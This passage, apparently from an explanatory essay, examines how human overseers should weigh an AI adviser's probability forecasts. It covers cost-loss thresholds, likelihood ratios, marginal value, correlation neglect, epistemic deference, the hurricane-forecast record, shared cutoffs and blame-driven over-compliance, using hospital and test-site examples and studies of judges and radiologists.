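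The base rate may be uncertain too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the costs fixed and averages net benefit over a range of base rates. Suppose the harmful share of the test site's changes fell from 10% to 5% while the AI's hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same. Only about 42% of its "hold" recommendations would then be correct, which is below the site's threshold of 0.5. Deferring would cost the site about 106 units per 1,000 changes, compared with 100 for releasing everything, so the AI's recommendations would have gone from useful to slightly harmful even though it could still tell harmful changes from harmless ones equally well.

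### Limits of the model

Relative value is based on average costs, but many people would pay extra to avoid a large loss. To account for this, Richardson replaces costs with utilities, numbers that express how much the user likes or dislikes each outcome. The formula for V stays the same, except that C/L becomes a ratio of utilities, which is lower for a risk-averse user.

Risk aversion can make forecasts either more or less valuable. If the test site's overseer were risk-averse enough to count each failure as twice its actual cost, their ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, closer to the base rate, and V would rise from 0.10 to 0.23. The same attitude at the hospital would lower the ratio from 0.05 to 0.025, further from the base rate, and V would fall from 0.33 to 0.11. Laugesen and colleagues built a measure of value from utilities and applied it to river-flow forecasts in Australia's Murray–Darling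 Basin. They found that forecasts were typically more valuable to risk-averse users, but the size of the effect depended on the decision and on the cost of precautions relative to the damage.

Forecasts that reduce costs on average can still increase them over a short run of decisions. Suppose the hospital receives 20 changes, 10 of them with a forecast of 0.02. Holding all 20 costs 20 units. Releasing those 10 reduces the cost to 10 if none is harmful, but there is an 18% chance that at least one is, which would bring the total to at least 30. Over 1,000 changes, using the forecasts would cost more than holding everything only if more than 25 of the 500 released changes were harmful. The chance of that is less than 1 in 50,000 if the failures are independent, but it would be higher if many changes shared the same hidden fault.

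Using utilities partly resolves this objection too, since a user can compare expected utilities for a single decision without relying on a long run. But Richardson's formula requires the consequences to stay the same over time. If a hospital has just had one serious failure, the next may do it much more harm, and its threshold should then fall.

Many decisions also have more than two options. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) extends the cost-loss model to decisions about how much protection to buy. If each unit of protection costs C and each unit of unmet need costs L, the user should buy enough that the chance of needing more is C/L. With a ratio of 0.05, a hospital should reserve enough engineers' hours to cover the repairs in 95% of weeks. Laugesen and colleagues found that reducing such a decision to a yes or no gave a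 misleading picture of value for forecasts more than a week ahead when precautions were relatively expensive.

Relative value compares the AI with a user who knows only the base rate, and that baseline can also be too easy to beat. Nichols argued in 1890, in one of the papers that followed Finley's, that the value of official forecasts depended on how much better people did with them than with "popular information concerning the weather", such as experience and weather signs. An engineer who has read the code also knows more than the base rate about a change, so 300 units may overstate what the AI saves the hospital.

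## Adding what the overseer knows

An engineer who has read the code may have noticed a fault that the AI missed. The overseer then has to combine the AI's forecast with the engineer's evidence and know when that evidence is strong enough to change the decision.

### How strong the evidence must be

The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.20 is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds:

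new odds = forecast odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the change is harmful than if it is harmless. The overseer should hold the change if the new odds are above the odds at their threshold p*, which means that

likelihood ratio > [p*/(1 − p*)] / [p/(1 − p)].

Suppose the AI gives a change a 0.02 probability of harm, or odds of 1 to 49. The hospital's threshold of 0.05 is odds of 1 to 19, so its overseer should hold the change only if their evidence is at least 2.6 times (49/19) as likely for a harmful change as for a harmless one. The test site's threshold of 0.5 is even odds, so its overseer needs evidence that is at least 49 times as likely for a harmful change.

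At a forecast of 0.60, or odds of 3 to 2 that the change is harmful, both overseers would normally hold the change and need evidence of safety to release it. The test site's overseer needs evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the change is harmless as if it is harmful, while the hospital's overseer needs evidence that is 28.5 times as likely.

| AI's forecast | Hospital | Test site |
|---|---|---|
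| 0.02 | Release, unless evidence is 2.6 times likelier if harmful | Release, unless 49 times likelier if harmful |
| 0.10 | Hold, unless 2.1 times likelier if harmless | Release, unless 9 times likelier if harmful |
| 0.20 | Hold, unless 4.75 times likelier if harmless | Release, unless 4 times likelier if harmful |
| 0.60 | Hold, unless 28.5 times likelier if harmless | Hold, unless 1.5 times likelier if harmless |

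Suppose an engineer has raised concerns about 60% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones. A concern then has a likelihood ratio of 6. Raising no concern has a ratio of 0.4/0.9, which makes it 2.25 times as likely when a change is harmless as when it is harmful. At the hospital, a concern is enough to hold a change at 0.02, and the lack of one is just enough to release a change at 0.10. The engineer's view would not alter the hospital's decision at 0.20 or 0.60. At the test site, a concern justifies holding a change at 0.20, and the lack of one justifies releasing a change at 0.60.

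The calculation depends on how often the engineer worries about harmless changes, not on how strongly they feel. At the test site, even if the engineer spotted every harmful change, their concern could justify holding a change with a forecast of 0.02 only if they raised concerns about no more than one in 49 harmless changes.

### Evidence the AI has already used

These figures assume that the engineer's evidence is independent of the AI's. This means that among harmful changes, the engineer must be no more likely to worry about those with a high forecast than those with a low one, and the same must hold among harmless changes. If the engineer is worried because of a failed test whose result the AI also read, the forecast already reflects that result, so an overseer who adjusts the forecast for the engineer's worry counts the test twice.

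Counting the same evidence twice can lead an overseer to release changes that should be held. Suppose the engineer has no concern about 200 of the 300 changes at 0.10, but only because they passed tests that the AI had already taken into account. Their risk is still 10%, but an overseer who treated the engineer's opinion as independent would put it at 4.7% and release them all. That would cost the hospital 400 units, compared with 200 for holding them.

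The overseer can test whether the engineer's concerns add information to the AI's forecast by measuring their likelihood ratio among past changes with the same forecast. If changes with a forecast of 0.10 were harmful equally often with and without a concern, the engineer added nothing to the forecast for those changes. If the engineer's evidence were independent of the AI's, about 40% of those with a concern and 5% of those without one would have been harmful.

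This cannot be learned from separate records for the AI and the engineer, even if both give calibrated probabilities. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, without data on how the two sets of predictions occur together, no combination of them can be guaranteed to be better than either one alone, except under restrictive conditions.

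### Marginal value

The AI's marginal value is what its advice adds to what the overseer already knows. Amin and colleagues define it as

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

where v(H) is the most that the human's information could save compared with having no information, and v(A, H) is the most that the human's and the AI's information could save together.

For the engineer described above, whose evidence is independent of the AI's, the costs per 1,000 changes are:

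| Information used | Hospital | Test site |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 1,000 | 200 |
| Engineer | 950 | 200 |
| AI | 700 | 190 |
| Engineer and AI | 620 | 178 |

The AI's marginal value is 330 units at the hospital and 22 at the test site, higher than the 300 and 10 it saves alone. At the test site, the engineer's opinion has no value by itself, because a concern raises the probability of harm from 10% to only 40%, which is below the site's threshold. But when the AI's forecast is 20%, a concern raises the probability to 60%, which is above the threshold.

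Amin and colleagues give a more extreme example with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. When treatment requires a high probability, the two opinions together could justify it even though neither would alone.

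Even an excellent AI can also add no value if the overseer already has the same information. Suppose the hospital's engineers already use their own tests to sort changes into the same four risk groups as the AI. The hospital would spend 700 units with or without the AI, so the AI's marginal value would be zero.

Now suppose those engineers get a much cruder AI that detects only whether a change affects the login system. As in the earlier example, there are 100 such changes, all in the safest group, and 8 are harmful. Used alone, this AI would be worthless to the hospital. Its overseer would hold every change with or without it, because login changes have an 8% risk and the others about 10%. But by combining it with their tests, the engineers can identify 100 changes in the safest group that are too risky to release. Holding those changes costs 100 units instead of the 160 that releasing them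 would cost, so the crude AI saves the engineers 60 units, while the excellent AI saved them nothing.

A developer can therefore raise an AI's test-set score with little effect on its marginal value by improving the AI only on cases the overseer already gets right.

### When two heads are worse than one

An overseer who combined all the evidence perfectly could never do worse, on average, by receiving the AI's advice. Real overseers can, and Amin and colleagues split the effect of the advice into two parts. For squared error and some similar measures,

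improvement from advice = marginal value − cost of misusing the advice.

Their model explores one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own. The human and the AI are both estimating an unknown quantity from many small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Each estimate has a precision, which rises with the number of clues behind it. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows at the start, τH that of the human's clues and τA that of the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are:

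- human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τH)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τA)
- human with AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term for the human with AI is the error if the two had no clues in common. The second is the error added by overlap, because the human counts each shared clue twice though the repeat adds no information.

Suppose τ₀ and τH are both 1, the overlap is 0.67 and the AI's precision is 0.5. The human's error is 0.500 without the AI's advice and 0.507 with it. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would have an error of 0.483. Using the advice correctly would therefore reduce the error by 0.017, but misusing it leaves the error 0.024 higher than correct use would.

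Which arrangement has the lowest error depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is. With τ₀ and τH still equal to 1, the formulas give:

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | τA below 1.55 | τA above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | τA below 0.68 | τA from 0.68 to 1.10 | τA above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | τA below 1 | Never | τA above 1 |

When less than half of the AI's information is redundant, advice always helps the human. With more overlap, it helps only if τA is above (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τH), so a weak AI does harm. Once λ passes

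1/2 + τH/[2(τ₀ + τH)],

which is 0.75 in this example, the assisted human always does worse than whichever of the two, the human or the AI, is better alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI improves and people's use of it does not. But in their model, AI alone is never the best option when the human combines the evidence correctly. They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new information from what the user already has.

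They also argue that overlap should stay roughly constant as an AI learns more from the same pool of data, but could change if the AI gained a new source of data, such as a sensor. They have not measured overlap in any real occupation. The model scores numerical estimates by squared error, so its thresholds do not carry over directly to a choice between holding and releasing.

The best-known evidence that experts neglect correlation comes from a 2023 experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not do so consistently and, as Amin and colleagues note, made diagnosis worse in some circumstances.

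Agarwal and his co-authors found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment and ignored the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that unless these errors could be corrected, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the human makes only the second error, giving the AI the weight that would be right if there were no overlap.

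### Advice that reduces investigation

Advice can also affect how much evidence people collect for themselves. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a fully rational person who receives AI advice, decides how much further to investigate, and then acts. The person stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort. Chen and colleagues judge the quality of the final decision without subtracting that effort, because the people affected by a decision often don't make the effort themselves.

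One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Not treating has a value of 0. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding, and the decisions are worth 0.364 on average. Suppose an AI identifies every severe case but gives no other information. The doctor treats the severe patients at once. Treatment would harm two out of three of the remaining patients, and further investigation is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor treats none of them. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is still better off overall because the AI saves effort worth 0.244, but some low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them.

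More informative advice does not always improve decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice lowers the quality of decisions, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers quality and then raises it. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower quality, because people may then rely on it instead of investigating.

When there are only two possible states, such as harmful and harmless, Chen and colleagues prove that advice cannot lower the average quality of the final decision. This holds however serious the errors are, but it depends on the model's assumption that the effort needed to find out the truth falls towards zero as the person becomes more certain of it.

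The hospital's perfect check does not work that way, because it costs 0.5 units however safe the change looks. Without forecasts, the overseer would check all 1,000 changes and release no harmful ones. With forecasts, the overseer would act on two groups without checking them, releasing the 500 changes with a forecast risk of 0.02, 10 of them harmful, and holding those at 0.60, 20 of them harmless. The total cost would fall from 600 to 535 units, because the hospital would spend 275 units less on checks while errors would cost 210 units more. Patients could bear much of that added error cost. An organisation that introduces an AI adviser should therefore track how many checks its staff make as well as what they decide.

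### Should advice replace the overseer's own reasons?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what to do when an authority knows much more than you do. Preemptionists think you should replace your own reasons with the authority's verdict, while defenders of the total evidence view think you should give the verdict great weight but consider it alongside your own reasons. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies both views to AI systems that are reliably better than their users in some domain, and defends the total evidence view.

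The main case for replacement is the track-record argument, which Lange traces to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority is right more often than you are, adding your own reasons to its judgment may make you less accurate. Replacement is especially attractive for a layperson whose own reasons are few or conflicting.

Lange raises three objections to replacement, all of which he thinks are stronger for AI than for human authorities:

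- An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. An AI's good record may lead people to assume that it has.
- People in a community that trusts a bad authority would have no way to recognise the problem. This is harder still if AI also shapes what they read, and if it shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that can expose a bad human expert.
- Users would give up their own grounds for a belief and might get nothing in return. A doctor who adopts an AI's unexplained diagnosis no longer has medical reasons for it.

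The second objection is weaker for an AI that reports calibrated probabilities, because a forecast of 0.55 conveys doubt that a bare verdict leaves out. The third is more about understanding than accuracy. An overseer could accept a loss of understanding for a routine software change, but not for a decision they must later explain to a patient's family.

One objection to the total evidence view is that people may weigh their reasons badly. If the engineer's evidence is independent, weighing it correctly lowers the hospital's cost from 700 to 620. But if the AI has already used that evidence, counting it twice, as described above, would raise the cost to 900. An overseer who cannot tell whether the AI has used the evidence may do better to use its forecast unchanged. Lange accepts that the view is demanding in practice.

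Lange's own rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: the question is outside the domain where the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. In every other case, the user ends up with the same belief as a preemptionist.

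The last condition matches the requirement that private evidence be independent, but the rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The likelihood ratio does, and it also shows why replacing the overseer's own reasons often leads to the same action as weighing them. At the test site, almost nothing an engineer could notice would justify holding a change when the forecast is 0.02, so the overseer can usually ignore their own reasons without denying that they count.

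The dispute is only about what to believe, so an overseer who accepts the AI's probability without question may still override its recommendation because of the costs of error.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is a rare case in which there is a public record of forecasts from both the AI and the experts who use it. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast of each storm's position and strength every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Its forecasters compare many computer models and then make their own judgment. The 2025 season was the first in which the NHC used AI-based models in real time, including one from Google DeepMind (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

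DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the official forecast at most ranges, according to the NHC's own figures. The table gives the average error of each in nautical miles for 2025, measured on the same set of forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
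| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model's short-range lead in the Atlantic as slight, but its error three days ahead was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. At five days, the official forecast was a little better, though that comparison rests on only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

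DeepMind's model kept its lead in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the Pacific up to 6 September. The model had again beaten the official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that it was still ahead in mid-October. The second season is important evidence because the 2025 results had already singled out the model, so picking the winner afterwards cannot explain its success in 2026. The Atlantic evidence is thin because the season there had ten named storms, only one of which became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

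That hurricane was Isaias, which hit Florida in October. Conventional models first predicted that it would head for south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

The NHC's forecasters use the model's track as one input rather than simply adopting it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that forecasters began using AI models alongside traditional ones after a period of testing. Traditional models solve equations for the atmosphere, while AI models rely on patterns learned from past weather, so the two make different types of errors. A second source has a high marginal value when its errors differ in this way. Hogsett also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the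 2025 track figures contradict this.

The forecasters are good at deciding which models to distrust. The main US weather model, the GFS, had an average five-day error of 362 nautical miles in the Atlantic, more than twice that of the official forecast.

Forecasters also still do better than DeepMind's model at some tasks. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecasts of wind strength were more accurate at every range. Three days ahead, their average error was 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for the model. In the Atlantic the two were about equal. Forecasters were also better than the available models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. But that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was only available in 2025, so the comparison doesn't show whether forecasters are better than that model.

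An AI that is good at one task may be bad at a closely related one. Lowry reports that in 2025 the European Centre's AI model predicted storms' tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple estimate based on past storms. A forecaster who trusted it on strength because of its record on tracks would have made the mistake that Lange's first condition is meant to prevent.

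Official forecasts also change less from one issue to the next. Between 2023 and 2025 they were steadier than the leading conventional models, and Cangialosi and colleagues note that this gives users a more reliable basis for planning. DeepMind's model predicted the track of Hurricane Lowell in 2026 much more accurately than the NHC did, but Lowry writes that the model's early forecasts shifted far more from one to the next. He adds that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials use each forecast to make costly decisions, such as whether to evacuate.

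A steadier forecast could therefore have lower quality but higher value. It may also be less consistent in Murphy's sense, because a forecaster who delays a change until the next forecast is not fully reporting their current judgment. The average track error doesn't measure the benefit to evacuation planners or the harm from a late warning.

These records compare the AI alone with forecasters who could see the AI's forecast. They do not show how well the same forecasters would have done without it, so we cannot use them to measure the marginal value of the AI's forecast. The NHC could measure this by having some forecasters prepare a track before seeing DeepMind's and revise it afterwards, then comparing the errors of both versions.

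## Overseers with different costs

So far, the hospital and the test site have each applied their own threshold to the AI's forecasts, but many overseers have less freedom to do this. A developer may build a single cutoff into an AI for all its users, or a manager may require everyone to follow the same rule. Overseers also face consequences of their own, such as blame or a lawsuit, which can lead them to make decisions that aren't best for the people affected.

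### One cutoff for two overseers

If the two overseers swapped thresholds, the hospital's cost would rise from 700 to 1,450 units per 1,000 changes, and the test site's from 190 to 520. The table gives the cost of every policy the two could share.

| Shared policy | Hospital | Test site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hold at 0.10 and above | 700 | 520 | 1,220 |
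| Hold at 0.20 and above | 1,000 | 280 | 1,280 |
| Hold at 0.60 only | 1,450 | 190 | 1,640 |
| Release everything | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |

The best shared threshold gives a total cost of 1,220 units, compared with 890 when each overseer uses their own. With no AI, the hospital would hold everything and the test site would release everything, for a total of 1,200. Compared with having no AI, the shared threshold lowers the hospital's cost by 300 units but raises the test site's by 320, so their combined cost is slightly higher.

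The best shared threshold also depends on who shares it. Holding one change at each place costs 2 units in total and releasing a harmful change at each costs 22, so the shared threshold is 2/22, or about 0.09. If a second test site joined, it would rise to 3/24, or 0.125. All three places would then release the changes at 0.10, and the hospital's total cost would be 1,000 units, the same as without the AI, even though its own changes and its costs per change had stayed the same.

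Richardson found a similar conflict in real forecasts. He turned the European Centre's rain probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts with cutoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each cutoff suited different users. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 gained substantially by acting whenever the probability of rain reached 0.2, but users with much higher ratios would have lost money by doing the same.

### Probabilities or verdicts

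An AI that supplies probabilities avoids this conflict because each overseer can apply their own threshold. Verdicts can work equally well if the developer asks each overseer for C and L and sets the cutoff accordingly. Deferring every time would then cost the hospital 700 units and the test site 190. Three labels would also be enough for these two overseers: "low" for a probability below 0.05, "high" for one above 0.5 and "medium" for the rest. The hospital would hold the medium and high changes, and the test site only the high ones. But an overseer with a ratio of 0.15 would need the medium group split at 0.15, and each new overseer could require another label.

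Tailored verdicts go out of date when costs change, for example when an urgent fix arrives. They are also harder to combine with the overseer's own knowledge than probabilities are. With the engineer from the previous section, whose evidence is independent of the AI's, the hospital's cost is 620 units if it sees the probabilities and 635 if it sees only verdicts tailored to its threshold. The test site's costs are 178 and 184. These differences are small, so most of the damage in the table comes from using a shared cutoff rather than from hiding the probability.

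An AI with several overseers should therefore give probabilities. If it also gives a verdict, each overseer should be able to see and change the cutoff.

### The case for a uniform rule

Organisations still have good reasons to want one rule. Suppose two people take turns as the hospital's overseer, one with a threshold of 0.05 and the other with a threshold of 0.15. The first would hold a change at 0.10 and the second would release it, although the patients and the possible damage are the same. In a court or a benefits office, this inconsistency would be unfair to the people whose cases went to the stricter official.

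A uniform rule is also easier to audit. If everyone uses a threshold of 0.05, an auditor can find every departure from the rule using only the forecasts and decisions. If overseers choose their own thresholds, almost any decision could be consistent with some set of costs, so the auditor cannot tell a considered judgment from a careless one.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random.

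These arguments favour a uniform method for setting thresholds more than a single threshold for everyone. An organisation could publish one schedule of costs, with a loss of 20 units for systems that affect patients and 2 for test systems, and require every overseer to calculate C/L from it. Two overseers considering the same change would then make the same decision, and an auditor could check that decision. The hospital and the test site would still have different thresholds, because a failure does ten times as much damage at the hospital.

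A single cutoff makes more sense when overseers' costs are similar or when nobody can verify the costs they report. For example, a test-site manager who wanted to avoid delays might understate the damage from failures.

### When the overseer has something to lose

In the calculations so far, C and L are costs to the organisation. The overseer may face a different set. Suppose the AI recommends releasing a change, the overseer holds it anyway, and it turns out to be harmless. If a manager then criticises the overseer for the needless delay, the overseer bears an extra cost, b. For a change with a probability p of harm, the overseer now compares

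- holding: C + (1 − p)b
- releasing: pL

and prefers to hold when

p > (C + b)/(L + b).

Suppose the AI recommends release for every change below 0.5, as in the earlier examples. With b = 3, the hospital overseer's threshold rises from 0.05 to 4/23, or about 0.17. The overseer now releases the 300 changes at 0.10, and the hospital's cost rises from 700 to 1,000 units. Holding every change without the AI would also cost 1,000 units, so the advice has lost all its value, even though the forecasts are as good as before and the overseer understands them perfectly.

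Less blame than this is enough to cause the harm. The overseer releases the changes at 0.10 once b passes about 1.1 units, roughly the cost of the delay. Above 3.75 units, the overseer also releases the changes at 0.20. The hospital's cost is then 1,450 units, and it would be better off without the AI.

Blame for wrongly following the AI has the opposite effect. If the overseer releases a change on the AI's advice and it causes harm, a manager may accuse them of rubber-stamping. Call the cost of this accusation d. With both kinds of blame, the threshold after a "release" recommendation is

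(C + b)/(L + b + d).

If b is 0 and d is 4, the test site overseer's threshold falls from 0.5 to 1/6. The overseer then holds the changes at 0.20, which costs the site 280 units, compared with 200 for releasing everything without the AI. The hospital's overseer already holds every change except those at 0.02, and would hold those too only if d were above 30.

The two kinds of blame cancel out when

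d/b = (L − C)/C,

which means that the penalties are in the same proportion as the harms. At the hospital, d would have to be 19 times b. At the test site they should be equal. A manager who criticises both mistakes equally therefore leaves the test site's threshold where it was but raises the hospital's.

### Recommendations as reference points

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an overseer who suffers more from a mistake after overriding the algorithm's recommendation than from the same mistake after following it. The recommendation becomes a reference point, so departing from it feels risky even if it contains no new information.

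In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a "release" recommendation raises the threshold to (C + b)/(L + b), as above. A "hold" recommendation lowers it to C/(L + b), where b is now the extra cost of releasing a harmful change against the AI's advice. Both shifts make the overseer more likely to follow the recommendation. They prove that if the organisation and the overseer otherwise agree about the costs, these shifts can raise the organisation's expected loss but never lower it.

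Institutions can create the extra cost. A doctor who departs from an algorithm's advice and harms a patient may have to justify the decision in court. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this pressure to be uneven, because needless caution often goes unnoticed. When a judge jails a defendant, for example, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have behaved well if released.

It can also come from the overseer's psychology. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and an overseer may see any result worse than the one the recommended action would have produced as a loss. If losses count double, the hospital's threshold is about 0.095 after a "release" recommendation and 0.026 after a "hold". None of its decisions would change, though 0.10 is only just above the first threshold. The test site's thresholds would be 0.67 and 0.33.

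One of their examples shows how much information over-compliance can destroy. The human and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and a case is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If both kinds of error cost the same, a human working alone is wrong 25% of the time. Suppose the algorithm recommends caution whenever its number is above one half. A human who combines this advice with their own number is wrong 12.5% of the time, but one who always complies for fear of blame is wrong 25% of the time, as often as a human working alone.

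McLaughlin and Spiess suggest letting the algorithm answer "don't know" in borderline cases. In the example, this lowers the error rate to 8.3% for a human without the bias, because three possible answers carry more information than two. A biased human also benefits from having no recommendation to defy in the borderline cases. McLaughlin and Spiess also recommend giving the more distorting recommendation less often.

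Giving overseers probabilities does not fully solve the problem. A doctor may read a high risk score as advice to order a test and fear going against it. McLaughlin and Spiess consider withholding scores near the threshold in such cases. This deprives the doctor of information, so it would help only if the pressure to comply were strong. A developer would need to measure that pressure first.

### How jurors judge radiologists

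Researchers have tested this kind of blame with mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists whom patients or families were suing over a missed brain bleed or chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

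| What participants learned about the brain-bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

If the damages were 100 units, a radiologist who was sued could expect to pay about 56 units without AI, 50 if the AI had made the same mistake and nearly 75 if they had contradicted a correct AI. The patient's injury is the same in all three cases. The difference between 50 and 75 roughly measures the extra cost in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

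The research team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the blame. In this follow-up, published in March 2026, 282 people read about the same missed bleed (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice. An independent first reading seems to remove most of the extra blame for contradicting the AI, but it adds work to every scan.

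All these participants judged cases that had ended in harm. The experiments do not measure blame for ordering needless tests after a false alarm, and there may be very little of it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up as a result.

Blame may also depend on whether the AI's advice is conventional. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas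 American courts use lay juries. In every version, a cancer patient was harmed after receiving a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
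| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, apparently by mistake.)

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that rejecting an AI's advice looks less reasonable when the advice is standard, while accepting and rejecting non-standard advice look about equally reasonable. But when doctors who gave the same dose are compared, US adults rated them 0.42 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended that dose, whether the dose was standard or not. Average ratings were also higher for both doses in both German groups, although two of those four differences were small enough to be due to chance. A doctor who wants to look reasonable in court therefore has a motive to follow the AI's advice, whether or not it is standard.

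### Judges and tennis umpires

Hypothetical cases can't show whether fear of blame changes real decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who already had access to an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk, without changing how the algorithm calculated risk.

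If judges used the algorithm only as a source of predictions, the new recommendations should have made no difference. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with high-risk ones before and after the policy. She found that decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which they had been using in only about 80% of cases, and this could explain part of the rise. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases just below the high-risk cutoff.

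Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame from judges to its designers if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation, but judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted from them.

Shielding overseers from blame in this way could improve decisions. Suppose the test site's overseer faces 4 units of blame for any harmful release, and so holds the changes at 0.20, which should be released. A "release" recommendation that removed this blame would reduce the site's cost from 280 to 190 units. McLaughlin and Spiess also accept that pressure to comply can help if the overseer's own costs were already distorted.

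Elections push judges in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendant misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have done little to improve safety.

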